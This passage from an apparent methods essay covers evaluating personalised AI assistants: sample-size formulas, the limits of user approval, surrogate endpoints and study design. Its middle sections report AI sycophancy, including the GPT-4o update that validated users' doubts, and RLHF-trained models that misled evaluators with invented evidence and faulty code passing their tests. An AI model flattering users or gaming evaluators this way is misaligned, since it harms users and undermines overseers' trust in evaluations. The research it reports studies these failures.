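| Rating | Shows how large the difference is and whether either system is good | People use scales differently, so it works best for comparing one user's ratings with each other |
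| Willingness to pay | Makes users weigh the benefit against other uses of their money | A hypothetical price costs nothing to name, and richer people can name higher ones |
| Later behaviour | Reflects actual use instead of an opinion about it | Habit, dependence or a lack of alternatives can also bring people back |

The first three measures rank the four systems in PRISM-X in the same order. That is reassuring, but people gave all three answers in the same session, so a long or flattering reply could have raised all of them. Later behaviour depends less on the user's first impression. A good test would record whether people actually return, because asking whether they would return only collects another opinion.

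Users have to see both systems to choose between them. That can be impossible when researchers want to measure success at a task, because someone who has solved a problem with one system already knows the answer when they try the other. Researchers then have to assign each user to one system at random and compare the groups.

### How many judgements it takes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of independent choices that a comparison requires. If users prefer the new system with probability 0.5 + δ, the number is about

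$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here α is the accepted risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 1 − β is the test's *power*, the probability of detecting a real difference. Each z is the matching point of the standard normal distribution. To detect a win rate of 55 percent against 50 percent, with α = 0.05 and a power of 80 percent, a study needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4 \times 0.05^2} \approx 785$$

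For a power of 90 percent, the number rises to 1,051. Because δ is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements.

The formula assumes independent judgements, but several from one user are usually related. Someone who likes short answers may choose the same system every time. If each user gives m judgements and two judgements from one user have an *intraclass correlation* of ρ, the required total grows by a factor of

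$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With four judgements per user and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The study then needs about 1,256 judgements from 314 users. The value of 0.2 is only an assumption, and the table shows how it affects other designs:

| Judgements per user | Total judgements | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 785 |
| 4 | 1,256 | 314 |
| 10 | 2,198 | 220 |
| 20 | 3,768 | 188 |

The study needs at least 785 × 0.2 = 157 people, however many judgements each person gives. Going from one judgement per person to four reduces the number of people needed by 471, while going from ten to twenty reduces it by only 32 and doubles each person's work.

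Ties raise the total further, because Lee's formula counts only decisive choices. If 22 percent of judgements are ties, the design with four judgements per user needs about 1,610 judgements from roughly 400 people.

Many real differences are smaller than 55 to 45. In PRISM-X, the individually tailored model won only about 52.7 percent of the first choices that went to either it or the pooled model. Detecting that margin with 80 percent power would take roughly 2,600 such choices, so it isn't surprising that a study of 530 people narrowly failed to confirm it.

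Lee found similar problems on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models on their own prompts. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, six had win rates within 10 points of 50 percent. The typical margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 votes to detect with 90 percent power. A comparison that finds no significant difference may therefore have too few votes to detect one, and doesn't show that the models are equally good.

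Lee suggests using a fixed set of prompts to make differences easier to detect, because results varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena. However, the margins Lee reports were not larger on MT-Bench, where the median was 28.5 points, compared with 32.1 on Chatbot Arena. A fixed set also brings back the designer's assumptions about what users ask, so it is a poor substitute for users' own tasks and is justified only when the budget leaves no choice.

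Lee also recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices, which is too few for a reliable estimate. In Lee's example, a system wins 56 percent of 50 choices, which implies that the full study needs 731 choices. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that win rate runs from about 42 to 70 percent. If the true rate were 70 percent, the study would need only 66 choices, while at 50 percent there would be no preference to detect. It is safer to decide in advance what margin would justify using the new system, and to use the pilot to find out how often people call a tie or misunderstand the questions.

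### When users approve of flattery

A large, well-designed study can measure approval precisely, but people sometimes approve of things that don't serve them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this for *sycophancy*, excessive agreement with or flattery of users. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model for eight turns. Half the models affirmed the user's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the others did so less often.

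In a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic model felt about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its responses about 9 percent higher in quality.

This experiment met most of the conditions for a good overall judgement, because participants had real conversations about their own problems. Nobody knew whether a given participant was in the wrong, so feeling more in the right was not necessarily a mistake. But the effects were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where an online community had judged the person in their position to be at fault. All three experiments measured intentions, so they don't show how often people actually failed to apologise.

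If two systems flatter users equally, the extra approval cancels out when they are compared. But personalisation could easily make one flatter more than the other, because a system that learns what each user approves of can also learn what flatters them. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings increased sycophancy along with approval.

### When approval was also the training signal

If developers train a system on users' approval and then measure its success by approval, the evaluation is circular, even though real people make every judgement. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

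According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, OpenAI tested the update in four ways:

- **Offline evaluations**, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- **A/B tests** suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.
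- **Safety evaluations** focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. No test required for release measured sycophancy.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28 because the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

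Users' ratings were used both to train the model and to evaluate it, so the A/B test could show that the new reward worked but gave only weak evidence that users were better off. Testing on new users didn't help because they judged by the same standard, just as new questions don't correct a rubric shared by training and evaluation. The expert testers noticed a problem because they judged the model by a different standard from the one it was trained on.

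OpenAI gives no figures and calls its explanation an early assessment. It believes several changes, including updates to memory and newer data, combined to weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The thumbs-up reward was therefore probably only part of the cause. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, also promised changes to training and new guardrails for honesty.

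Almost all chat models learn from human approval to some degree, but this doesn't make every overall judgement circular. If two methods use the same underlying model, its learned habit of pleasing people should affect both about equally. CAPE learns from preference profiles rather than overall approval, so users' choices would be a fairly independent test of it, and a less independent test of a rival trained on those users' overall ratings.

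### Approved but wrong

People can also approve of an answer because they can't tell it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitated human approval, then had people check the outputs. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They earned more for correct decisions.

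| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence, and produced faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on true correctness, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

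*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, describes serious faults in the training setup. The reward models for the question task weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training was given so little of the passage that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions couldn't be answered from it. The setup also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

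The three researchers corrected these faults for the general reward model, and also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings.

The original results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes a model misleading, but much better evidence about how reliable approval is as a measure. The evaluators approved more wrong answers after training, although they had an incentive to find the errors and, in the programming task, spent slightly more time looking. A developer who saw only the rise in approval would have thought the models had improved.

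*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) found a similar problem in a subject where mistakes can be dangerous. Participants rated how confident they felt about answers and how hard the advice would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those that experts considered flawed. These ratings were not overall judgements, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they were equal, but the result gives little reason to rely on users to catch the flaws.

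### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Even a correct answer may not help people, and they may not know in advance which answer will. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve 300 mathematics and trivia questions with step-by-step plans from language models. For each question, people saw two plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately. The researchers then randomly assigned them one of the two plans to follow.

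Users differ in skill, so a plan could look good just because a strong solver used it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In simplified form, the probability that user j answers correctly with plan i is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

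where θ<sub>j</sub> is the user's skill, β<sub>i</sub> is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly skill affects the result. The model also uses the time that people took. The more helpful of two plans is the one that makes the same question easier.

Most people preferred the more helpful plan for 52.0 percent of the mathematics questions and 55.7 percent of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50 percent. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan slightly more often, at 58.7 and 56.3 percent, and six reward models did about as badly as people.

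In one mathematics question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, and the solver must find how many three-pointers she makes per game. Most people preferred a plan that first adds up the points for the whole season, but only 30 percent of those who used it answered correctly. Everyone who used the less popular plan, which works game by game, answered correctly.

The figures near 50 percent probably understate how often people chose the better plan, because only about seven people tried each plan and the experiment must sometimes have misidentified the more helpful one. If people chose the better plan 60 percent of the time, but the experiment identified it correctly only 75 percent of the time, the two would agree in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55 percent of cases. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Balepur and colleagues compared people who happened to get the plan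 they preferred with people who got the other one, and found little difference in accuracy or speed.

People also gave their preferences before they had used the plans. Some flaws appear only in use, such as a search that leads to the wrong page, so a verdict after the task might have been more accurate, which is another reason to ask for the overall judgement at the end. People also don't always prefer length, since they favoured plans with fewer steps in this study but tended to choose longer replies in PRISM-X.

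### Satisfied customers whose task failed

Asking users afterwards doesn't solve the problem if they can't see the result. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between AI customer service agents and simulated customers. The customer's task was not completed in 57.5 percent of the conversations that the raters found satisfactory, compared with 57.3 percent of the whole sample, so a satisfactory rating was essentially useless for predicting success. Ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were no more informative. When the researchers deliberately degraded an agent, the highest-rated degraded version was a conversation that broke off in the middle of the task.

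The raters were reading other people's conversations and had nothing at stake. A real customer would eventually notice that a refund had not arrived, but a satisfaction survey usually comes before then. An LLM judge did much better when it could see the agent's actions and the customer's goal and was told to put resolving the task first. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0 percent had failed, compared with 40.2 percent of all those it judged.

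By contrast, *Putting HUMANS first (2026)* found that when voice-based models carried out tasks for users, average satisfaction with each model correlated at 0.87 with the share of task steps it completed. The two results are compatible because averages over many conversations can separate a model that usually succeeds from one that usually fails, even if satisfaction is a poor guide to success in any one conversation. The averages are less useful for comparing models that perform similarly. For example, one model completed 64.1 percent of steps and scored 4.27 out of 6 for satisfaction, while another completed 61.2 percent and scored 4.43.

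### Effects that appear later

Some benefits fade after users give their overall judgement. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to models that varied in how much they acted like a friend. The friendlier models improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the distant ones. That advantage shrank with repeated use, and people's psychological and social health did not improve. A survey given only after the first conversation would have captured the improvement in mood but missed both of these later results.

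A later survey needs a control group, because people's opinions of an assistant change as they get used to it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model remembered earlier conversations for one group, had a summary of the user's survey answers for another, and had no personal information for a third. Repeated use changed perceptions of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness more than personalisation did. Without the third group, the researchers could have mistaken the effects of repeated use for effects of personalisation. Personalisation did affect what people disclosed and how they responded to advice, which a question about satisfaction might not have revealed.

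### Which claims need more than approval

None of this makes approval a second-rate measure of everything. On matters such as tone or level of detail, no expert has the authority to overrule the user. Balepur and colleagues also warn that optimising only for measured helpfulness could become paternalistic. What else a study must measure depends on what its authors want to claim:

| Claim | What the study needs beside approval |
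|---|---|
| Users prefer this system | Nothing more, if the compared systems did not train on users' approval |
| A system that trained on approval serves users better | A measure that training did not use, and a test for flattery |
| Its answers are more often correct | Known answers, or experts with enough time to check |
| It helps people get things done | Success and time on real tasks, with users assigned to systems at random |
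| It improves people's decisions or wellbeing | A follow-up after days or weeks, with a control group |

Patients using the medical assistant can say which explanation they would rather have had, but clinicians would need to check whether the advice about going to hospital was right. Only a follow-up could show whether the patients who needed to go to hospital did so.

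## Telling a diagnostic measure from an outcome measure

A test of a personalised assistant may produce half a dozen scores, and it is rarely clear from their names which ones show whether users are better off. Most can be classified by asking whether a method that doesn't assume the same preference model could score well by serving users well. If it couldn't, the measure is diagnostic.

A hypothetical rival to the medical assistant has no list of attributes. It works out that the patient mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital tonight, and gives a clear answer. The table applies the test to five common measures.

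| Measure | Could the rival score well by helping the patient? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute match, such as PrefAlign | No, it gets credit only if its answer happens to suit the listed attributes | Diagnostic |
| Number of questions needed | No, the count is the same whether its answer is good or bad | Diagnostic |
| Accuracy of the inferred profile | No, it has no profile to grade | Diagnostic |
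| Blind overall choice | Yes, if the patient prefers its answer | Outcome |
| Task success | Yes, if the patient ends up doing the right thing | Outcome |

The number of questions an assistant asks is the least obvious case. An assistant that asks none gets the best possible count, so a method can score well without having a preference model or serving users well. If the count is the number of questions needed to reach a target match, it also depends on the list. Questions take users effort to answer, so the count is worth reporting as a measure of that effort.

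The accuracy of an inferred profile can look like an outcome measure when it is tested on real people's choices. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) had ten people choose repeatedly between two cancer classifiers after seeing how many cases each got right and wrong. A search procedure used these choices to infer how much each person valued catching a cancer compared with correctly clearing a healthy patient. On average, the inferred weights predicted 91 percent of each person's next 15 choices.

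This is good evidence that the procedure recovers the trade-off, but every choice was between the same kinds of counts, so the test couldn't show what else people cared about. Participants said that a description of the consequences of wrong predictions would have made comparison easier. The study also had no baseline. All ten people put more weight on catching cancers, so a rule that always picked the classifier that missed fewer cancers might also have predicted many of their choices.

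The two outcome measures remain outcome measures only if they don't depend on the preference model. If an LLM judge decides whether a task succeeded by applying the method's own rubric, "task success" just measures attribute match again.

### Tests of what only one group learned

Education researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new curriculum. Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, call a test *treatment-inherent* if it covers content that the experimental group studied and the control group didn't. A *treatment-independent* test covers content that both groups studied. For example, pupils who take Latin will beat other pupils on a Latin test. Their scores show that they learned some Latin, but not that schools should teach it. A test of English vocabulary would be fair to both groups and could reveal a wider benefit.

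Slavin and Madden compared the two kinds of test in 17 studies from reviews by the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that assesses research on educational programmes. In mathematics, the average effect size was 0.45 on inherent tests and −0.03 on independent ones. In reading, it was 0.51 and 0.06. An effect size here is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within groups.

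The gap may not all be inflation, because a general test may not measure something useful that the experimental group learned. Whether a test favours the experimental group also depends on the comparison group. Daisy Quest is software that teaches young children to recognise the separate sounds in words. In one study, children who used it scored 0.85 standard deviations higher on tests of that skill than children who had no such lessons, but 0.46 lower than children whose teacher covered the same material. Slavin and Madden therefore count the same tests as inherent in the first comparison and independent in the second. The −0.46 also lowers the reading average for independent tests. Without it, that average would be about 0.17, still only a third of the average for inherent tests.

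A test can be fair to both groups without showing that the content was worth learning. The comparison with the teacher shows which method taught the sounds better, but only a reading test could show whether either method helped children read. Similarly, CAPE and the reinforcement-learning method it is compared with both learned from PrefDisco, so the matching score compares them reasonably fairly, but it is still a diagnostic measure.

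Slavin and Madden criticised the What Works Clearinghouse for averaging both kinds of result together. Version 5.0 of the clearinghouse's handbook rejects outcome measures that are *overaligned*, meaning that they give one group an unfair advantage, as when a test uses reading materials or vocabulary from the intervention. The handbook makes an exception for content that anyone would have to be taught, such as the alphabet. The clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) still applies these standards to new reviews.

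Under a separate rule, the clearinghouse treats a measure as non-independent if the intervention's developers created it, or if the study's researchers created it and it isn't in broader use. In some subject areas, results from non-independent measures can't be a study's main findings.

Evaluations of preference-based methods need both rules. A rubric adopted from another organisation has an independent author, but it is still overaligned if the method trained on its criteria. Slavin and Madden consider inherent tests useful for building theories and for improving a programme during development, and diagnostic measures are useful for the same purposes.

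### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure a *surrogate endpoint*, which is quicker or easier to observe. For example, *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) mentions that HIV researchers use CD4 counts, which measure a type of immune cell.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for when a surrogate can replace the true outcome. The treatment must affect both, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) expresses the last and most demanding condition as independence. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

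$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

For the medical assistant, this means that once you know how well an answer matches the patient's profile, also knowing which method produced it doesn't improve your estimate of how much the answer helped.

A high correlation is not enough to meet this condition. Suppose a patient's benefit equals the matching score under the old method but the score minus 1 under the new one, because the new method's questions are tiring. The correlation between score and benefit is perfect within each method. Yet if the new method raises the average score from 3.0 to 3.8, the average benefit falls from 3.0 to 2.8.

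The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991, is a famous case of a misleading surrogate. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The trial selected patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

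A preference score may predict which existing answers people like but mispredict the effect of a new method. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) makes the related point that what makes a model good at predicting disease differs from what makes its predictions a good surrogate endpoint in a trial.

Preference evaluation also differs from drug trials in other ways. Counting deaths can take years, while users can make an overall choice in minutes, so developers have a weaker excuse for relying on a surrogate. An overall choice is also a less clear outcome than death, because users may choose a response that flatters them, and their choice is itself only a surrogate for lasting benefit. Most importantly, a model in training can raise its score by exploiting a judge's mistakes, which a drug can't do with faulty laboratory equipment.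 A preference score that worked well on past models is therefore probably less dependable than a surrogate with a good record in past drug trials.

Medical statisticians also validate surrogates across many trials, by checking whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate had larger effects on the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this trial-level approach to offline evaluations of LLM systems. Technology companies do something similar with a *surrogate index*, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-run measures. A developer with results from 20 past A/B tests could plot the change in rubric score against the change in users' choices. If rubric gains below 0.3 points have often come with no improvement for users, a new gain of 0.2 is not a good reason to release a system.

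### Regressing overall choices on item scores

A developer without a history of past tests can start with one experiment. Users choose between an answer from the new method and one from the old. People who don't know the users' choices then score both answers on each item in the preference model. A logistic regression relates the choices to the differences in item scores:

$$P(\text{new chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\gamma + \sum_k \beta_k \,(x_k^{\text{new}} - x_k^{\text{old}})\Big)$$

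Here x<sub>k</sub> is an answer's score on item k, and β<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly that item is associated with the choice. A negative β<sub>k</sub> means users may dislike what the item rewards. γ is the new method's advantage or disadvantage when the item scores are equal. If the items capture everything that matters about the change of method, as Prentice's condition requires, γ is 0.

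Suppose the only item is an overall match score with β = 0.8, and the new answers always score 1 point higher. With γ = 0, users would choose the new method σ(0.8) = 69 percent of the time. If γ is −0.5, they choose it only σ(0.3) = 57 percent of the time, because something the score doesn't cover removes more than half of its lead.

Unexplained choices can have causes other than a missing attribute. Random errors in the item scores tend to weaken the estimated β, which can push γ away from 0 even if the list is complete. People are also inconsistent, so the developer should compare the regression's accuracy with how often users agree with one another, or with themselves when they see the same pair again.

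The developer should then repeat the test on outputs optimised for the items, for example by generating 64 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest total score. If the original regression predicts that users will choose these answers 80 percent of the time but they choose them only 55 percent of the time, the items no longer predict the outcome under the kind of optimisation the method will apply.

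### When the items account for most choices

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) carried out the first part of this test on speech. Native Japanese speakers who understood English heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. They first chose the better version overall, then compared the two on five dimensions where ties were allowed: the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults.

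Three people judged most pairs. For each of the five dimensions, the researchers subtracted the votes for version B from the votes for version A and divided by the number of raters, then added the results with equal weights. A logistic regression on this total correctly predicted the majority's overall choice for 93.0 percent of 302 pairs, when tested only on pairs not used to fit it. A more flexible model with separate weights did no better, at 92.1 percent. For Spanish, where raters agreed less, the equal-weight total correctly predicted 82.6 percent of choices.

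Five items and a simple combining rule can account for most overall choices. However, the same people supplied both the choices and the dimension scores, and they may have favoured the winner they had already picked when they scored the dimensions. Agreement fell considerably in the MultiPref data when Pan and colleagues replaced raters' own grades with other people's, and SpeechCritic's 93 percent might also fall considerably if different people scored the dimensions.

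The researchers also generated most of the recordings to vary along these five dimensions, which gave any sixth quality less chance to affect the choices. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the dimensions are exhaustive or cause the overall choice. They also didn't repeat the test on speech optimised for the five dimensions.

Another of their experiments shows that better item scores don't guarantee a better overall verdict. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro hints from acoustic measurements that they had calibrated against human judgements, which raised its agreement with people on the dimensions from 42.3 to 48.5 on a 100-point scale. Its accuracy on the overall choice didn't detectably change, going from 71.3 to 69.9 percent.

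### When compliance and preference come apart

Audio description is spoken narration of what a video shows, for people who are blind or have low vision. In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) compiled 45 rules for describing university lectures, 24 from professional guidelines and 21 of their own. GPT-5.5 then scored descriptions using a shortened version of the rules.

This rubric worked well as a diagnostic measure. The researchers wrote pairs of descriptions that differed in one respect, so that only one description in each pair followed the relevant rule. GPT-5.5 gave the two descriptions different overall scores in 72 percent of pairs, and it scored the compliant one higher in 88.3 percent of those.

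Four blind or low-vision people then chose between descriptions in 400 pairs. The rubric's overall score matched 54 to 73 percent of each person's choices. Agreement was not higher partly because of how the rubric scored length. Its category scores matched 89.1 percent of the raters' choices when descriptions differed in whether they named what the lecturer was pointing at, but only 16.5 percent when they differed in length, because the raters preferred the longer descriptions that the rules penalize. In a regression of choices on item scores, a length item like this would probably have a negative β.

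The raters may have been wrong about length, though. They heard each description on its own, so a long one never overlapped with the lecture audio. Their preference could have been different if they had watched the complete video, which is a good reason to collect outcome measures under realistic conditions.

Psychias and Gao also fitted a logistic regression to three raters' choices, using differences in six automatic metrics. It matched 70.3 percent of the fourth rater's choices. On average, the other three raters agreed with any one rater on just 64.1 percent of pairs, so disagreement between people probably accounts for much of what the regression couldn't explain. These figures are rough because there were only four raters.

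Finally, the researchers trained models further on pairs in which the preferred description followed the rules or had won an AI judge's comparison. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the rubric score for compliance with the rules rose from 5.37 to 6.32 out of 10, but the score on a simpler automatic check of some of the same rules fell from 0.839 to 0.745. Direct comparisons by two LLM judges produced no clear winner. The raters did not compare descriptions from before and after training, so we don't know which they would have preferred.

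Psychias and Gao suggest making the rule about pointing a firm requirement and letting users set the length. This seems sensible, and it shows how a diagnostic measure can become more useful once we know from an outcome measure which items users agree with.

### Which reward-model scores predict preference after training

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose or that is known to be correct. Accuracy is a diagnostic measure, while the outcome is whether people prefer the language model trained with the reward model.

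Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of measure in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, but used a different reward model to choose the training examples for each. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models, without knowing which was which. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

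Accuracy on individual human choices was the best predictor of the votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any weak spot. A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the votes. Training depends on telling individual answers apart, and a reward model can rank whole systems correctly without being good at that. RewardBench, then a widely used benchmark, had a negative correlation with the votes among these nine reward models.

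With only nine reward models, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The accuracy test and the final votes also came from Chatbot Arena users, so the result shows that a reward model's agreement with users' approval predicts later approval, but not that either predicts correctness or lasting benefit.

Later research suggests that how well benchmark scores predict results depends on how developers use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on its harder benchmark correlated strongly with results from best-of-N selection. The scores were also a helpful guide for reinforcement learning, but results could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models, so choosing the reward model with the highest score is not enough.

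In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer failure with reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising. The researchers then checked how often each reward model chose the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's.

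Across all the reward models used for training, plain accuracy correlated with the trained policies' performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. Counting a choice as correct only if the reason was also sound raised the correlations to between 0.92 and 0.96. But the size of this gap depends heavily on one model, RRM-32B. The published figures for the other six reward models give correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy with a sound reason. Plain accuracy therefore seems to predict ordinary differences fairly well but to miss the collapse seen with RRM-32B, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

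Lai and colleagues' stricter measure looks promising, but it has not passed the test that Frick and colleagues set, because the trained policies were scored by their average on eight automated benchmarks rather than by people's choices. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and then judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

Evidence is weakest for personalised reward models, which predict what a particular user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' benchmark rankings with their rankings when used for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. Its own benchmark matched those later rankings better than two alternatives did, but the rank correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The reported values are consistent with a comparison of just six reward models, too few to distinguish such correlations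 from chance. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different tastes in qualities such as formality and conciseness, but leaves the effect on trained policies to future work.

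## A study design that keeps the two measures apart

Developers are most tempted to present a diagnostic measure as an outcome measure after they have seen the results. If a new method raises the matching score but users don't choose it more often overall, developers can report the matching score first, and readers may not notice. Developers can prevent this by deciding what each score can prove before they collect any scores.

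Suppose the developers of the medical assistant have built a version that asks up to five questions about a patient's preferences. They want to compare it with the current version, which answers immediately.

### Fixing the claim and the role of every score

The claim that personalisation improves the assistant is testable only if it specifies the users, the alternative and the judgement. For example, the claim could be that adults asking about a new symptom in their own words prefer the conversation with the new version to the one with the current version. The developers also choose the smallest benefit that would justify a release, such as a win rate of 55 percent, and recruit enough people to detect it.

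They then name one primary outcome and give every other score a role:

| Score | Role | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' blind overall choice | Primary outcome | The whole 95 percent interval must lie above 50 percent |
| Clinicians' check of the advice about going to hospital | Guardrail | Errors may rise by at most 1 percentage point |
| Match between answer and profile | Diagnostic | Can't support the claim |
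| Accuracy of the inferred profile | Diagnostic | Can't support the claim |
| Number of questions | Diagnostic | Can't support the claim |
| LLM judge's overall verdict | Diagnostic | Can support the claim only after correction with patients' own verdicts |

A *guardrail* is a limit on harm that applies however good the other results are. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three roles in a framework for testing products on simulated users. Having a single primary outcome makes a false positive less likely. If the new version makes no difference and the developers test ten independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, they have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect.

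*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows why the thresholds should also be fixed in advance. Han and Kim tested whether LLM judges rank nine chatbots in the same order as people, using 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena that already had a user's vote. They froze the prompt, the hypotheses and the analysis code before requesting any of the judges' verdicts on these comparisons. They predicted a median rank correlation above 0.8 between judges and voters, but it was 0.67, with individual judges ranging from 0.17 to 0.89. If they had chosen the threshold afterwards, they could easily have counted 0.67 as good agreement.

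Plans usually change, so the developers also need a log of deviations. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the results of three others, and reported both the change and its timing. Li (2026) recorded what was already known at the time of each change to the plan for *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a study of how well judges compare successive versions of AI agents. But Li kept the plan in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm its date as they could with a public registry.

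### Sealing the outcome data

The developers need human feedback while they work, but it should come from different people than the feedback used to test the finished method. They can divide the patients, rather than the conversations, into a development group and a confirmation group, so that the same patient's tastes don't affect both. Someone outside the team keeps the confirmation group's verdicts from the developers until the method, the judge's prompt and the analysis are final.

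Without this seal, the results are again subject to the optimizer's curse. If the developers compare 20 equally good versions, each on a separate set of 400 choices, the winner's measured win rate will be about 4.7 percentage points too high on average. If they use a disappointing result from the confirmation group to repair the method, those patients become development data, so the next test needs new patients.

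The tasks should also come from outside the project, or the developers may unintentionally pick questions for which jargon and empathy matter most. Patients can bring their own questions. If the clinicians' check needs a rubric, clinicians who haven't seen the attribute list should write it, and the developers must not train on it.

### Crossing methods with preference models

Before paying for patients, the developers can find out whether the method's lead depends on its own assumption about what people want. In a *crossed test*, they create simulated users under several preference models and run every method on every kind of user. Three kinds would suit the medical assistant:

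- **Weighted sum:** the user adds up the grades with personal weights and picks the answer with the higher total.
- **Must-haves:** the user rejects any answer without clear advice on when to go to hospital, and applies the weighted sum to the rest.
- **Inconsistent choice:** for each comparison, the user picks one attribute at random, favouring the important ones, and chooses the answer that is better on it.

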